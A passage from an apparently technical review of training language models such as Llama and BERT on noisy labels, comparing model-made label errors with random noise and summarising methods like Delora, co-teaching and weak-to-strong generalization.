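| AG-News | 4 | 96.2 | 88.4 | 88.9 | 88.6 |

The LSTM's mistakes and random errors do similar harm, differing by no more than three points on any dataset. This is the strongest evidence that the type of noise matters less for large pretrained models. With two classes, uniform noise and flips to one class are the same, so the 1.3-point difference on SST-2 shows how much these figures vary by chance.

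Two features of the experiment weaken the conclusion. First, the LSTM has to mislabel at least 40% of the texts to supply 40% noise, so it is a poor classifier, and its mistakes may affect Llama almost as random noise would. Second, Llama seems to have memorised the labels. Its 64.6% on SST-2 is close to the 65.1% of a BERT model trained to the end on film reviews with the same noise, whereas BERT reached 85.9% when training was stopped early. This much memorisation may hide differences between the kinds of noise that would show earlier in training.

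Small-loss selection did no better than chance here. On both review datasets at 40% noise, 59% to 61% of the labels it selected were correct for every kind of noise, compared with the 60% expected from random selection.

Yuan and colleagues propose Delora, which trains two LoRA modules side by side. It restricts one late in training, so that this module learns mainly clean patterns, and the other early, so that it absorbs the wrong labels. Delora treats a label as correct if the first module fits it better than the second does. GPT-4o helps to train this detector and relabels the suspect examples. Delora ranked first at every noise setting.

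On real noise, the larger model brought little by itself:

| Dataset | Wrong labels | Smaller model | Llama | Llama with co-teaching | Llama with Delora |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 50% | 47.0 | 49.8 | 46.5 | 60.1 |
| Yorùbá | 33% | 64.7 | 67.0 | 66.2 | 78.6 |
| AlleNoise | 15% | 63.7 | 65.8 | 65.3 | 76.3 |

The smaller models are the ones used by Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues and by Rączkowska and colleagues. Llama beats them by only two to three points. Co-teaching lowers Llama's accuracy on all three datasets, although it usually helped under artificial noise. Delora's gains are large, but some must come from GPT-4o's knowledge of the texts. On Yorùbá and AlleNoise, Delora outscores the smaller models trained on clean labels.

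### When a language model writes the labels

Yuan and colleagues also had GPT-4o classify the test texts of their five English datasets directly, and it got 8% to 29% of them wrong. Such errors depend on how the classes are related, as Ye and colleagues found with Llama-3-70b. *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* fine-tuned BERT on language models' labels for four datasets, found problems beyond a modest fall in accuracy, and concludes that such labels are not a safe substitute for human ones.

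*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) offers a benchmark for comparing these errors directly. The task is to detect when a language model's answer does not fit the documents the model received. The benchmark has clean training labels and four noisy sets: labels from a language model acting as judge, dissenting labels from a single annotator, dissenting labels drawn from all annotators, and randomly flipped labels.

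OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) has the most direct comparison of a model's errors with random ones. It trains a strong pretrained model on labels from a weaker model. One experiment keeps the accuracy of the labels fixed and changes only which of them are wrong. Some versions use the weak model's own errors, random flips, or flips on the longest or shortest texts. Others flip the labels of the examples on which a strong model trained on true labels is least confident, or of those it gets right with most confidence.

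The strong model's results varied widely between these versions, even though the labels were equally accurate. When the label errors were the weak model's own, it often generalised well at first and then began to reproduce them. When they were random flips, it often kept improving throughout training, learning the correct labels without fitting the wrong ones.

A pretrained student can thus be better than its labels for part of training, and stopping early would preserve some of that gain. BERT was never better than its labels on the Hausa headlines. The difference may come from how simple the errors are, since a model can easily learn a keyword from the first few hundred examples, while a weak model's confusions are harder to copy.
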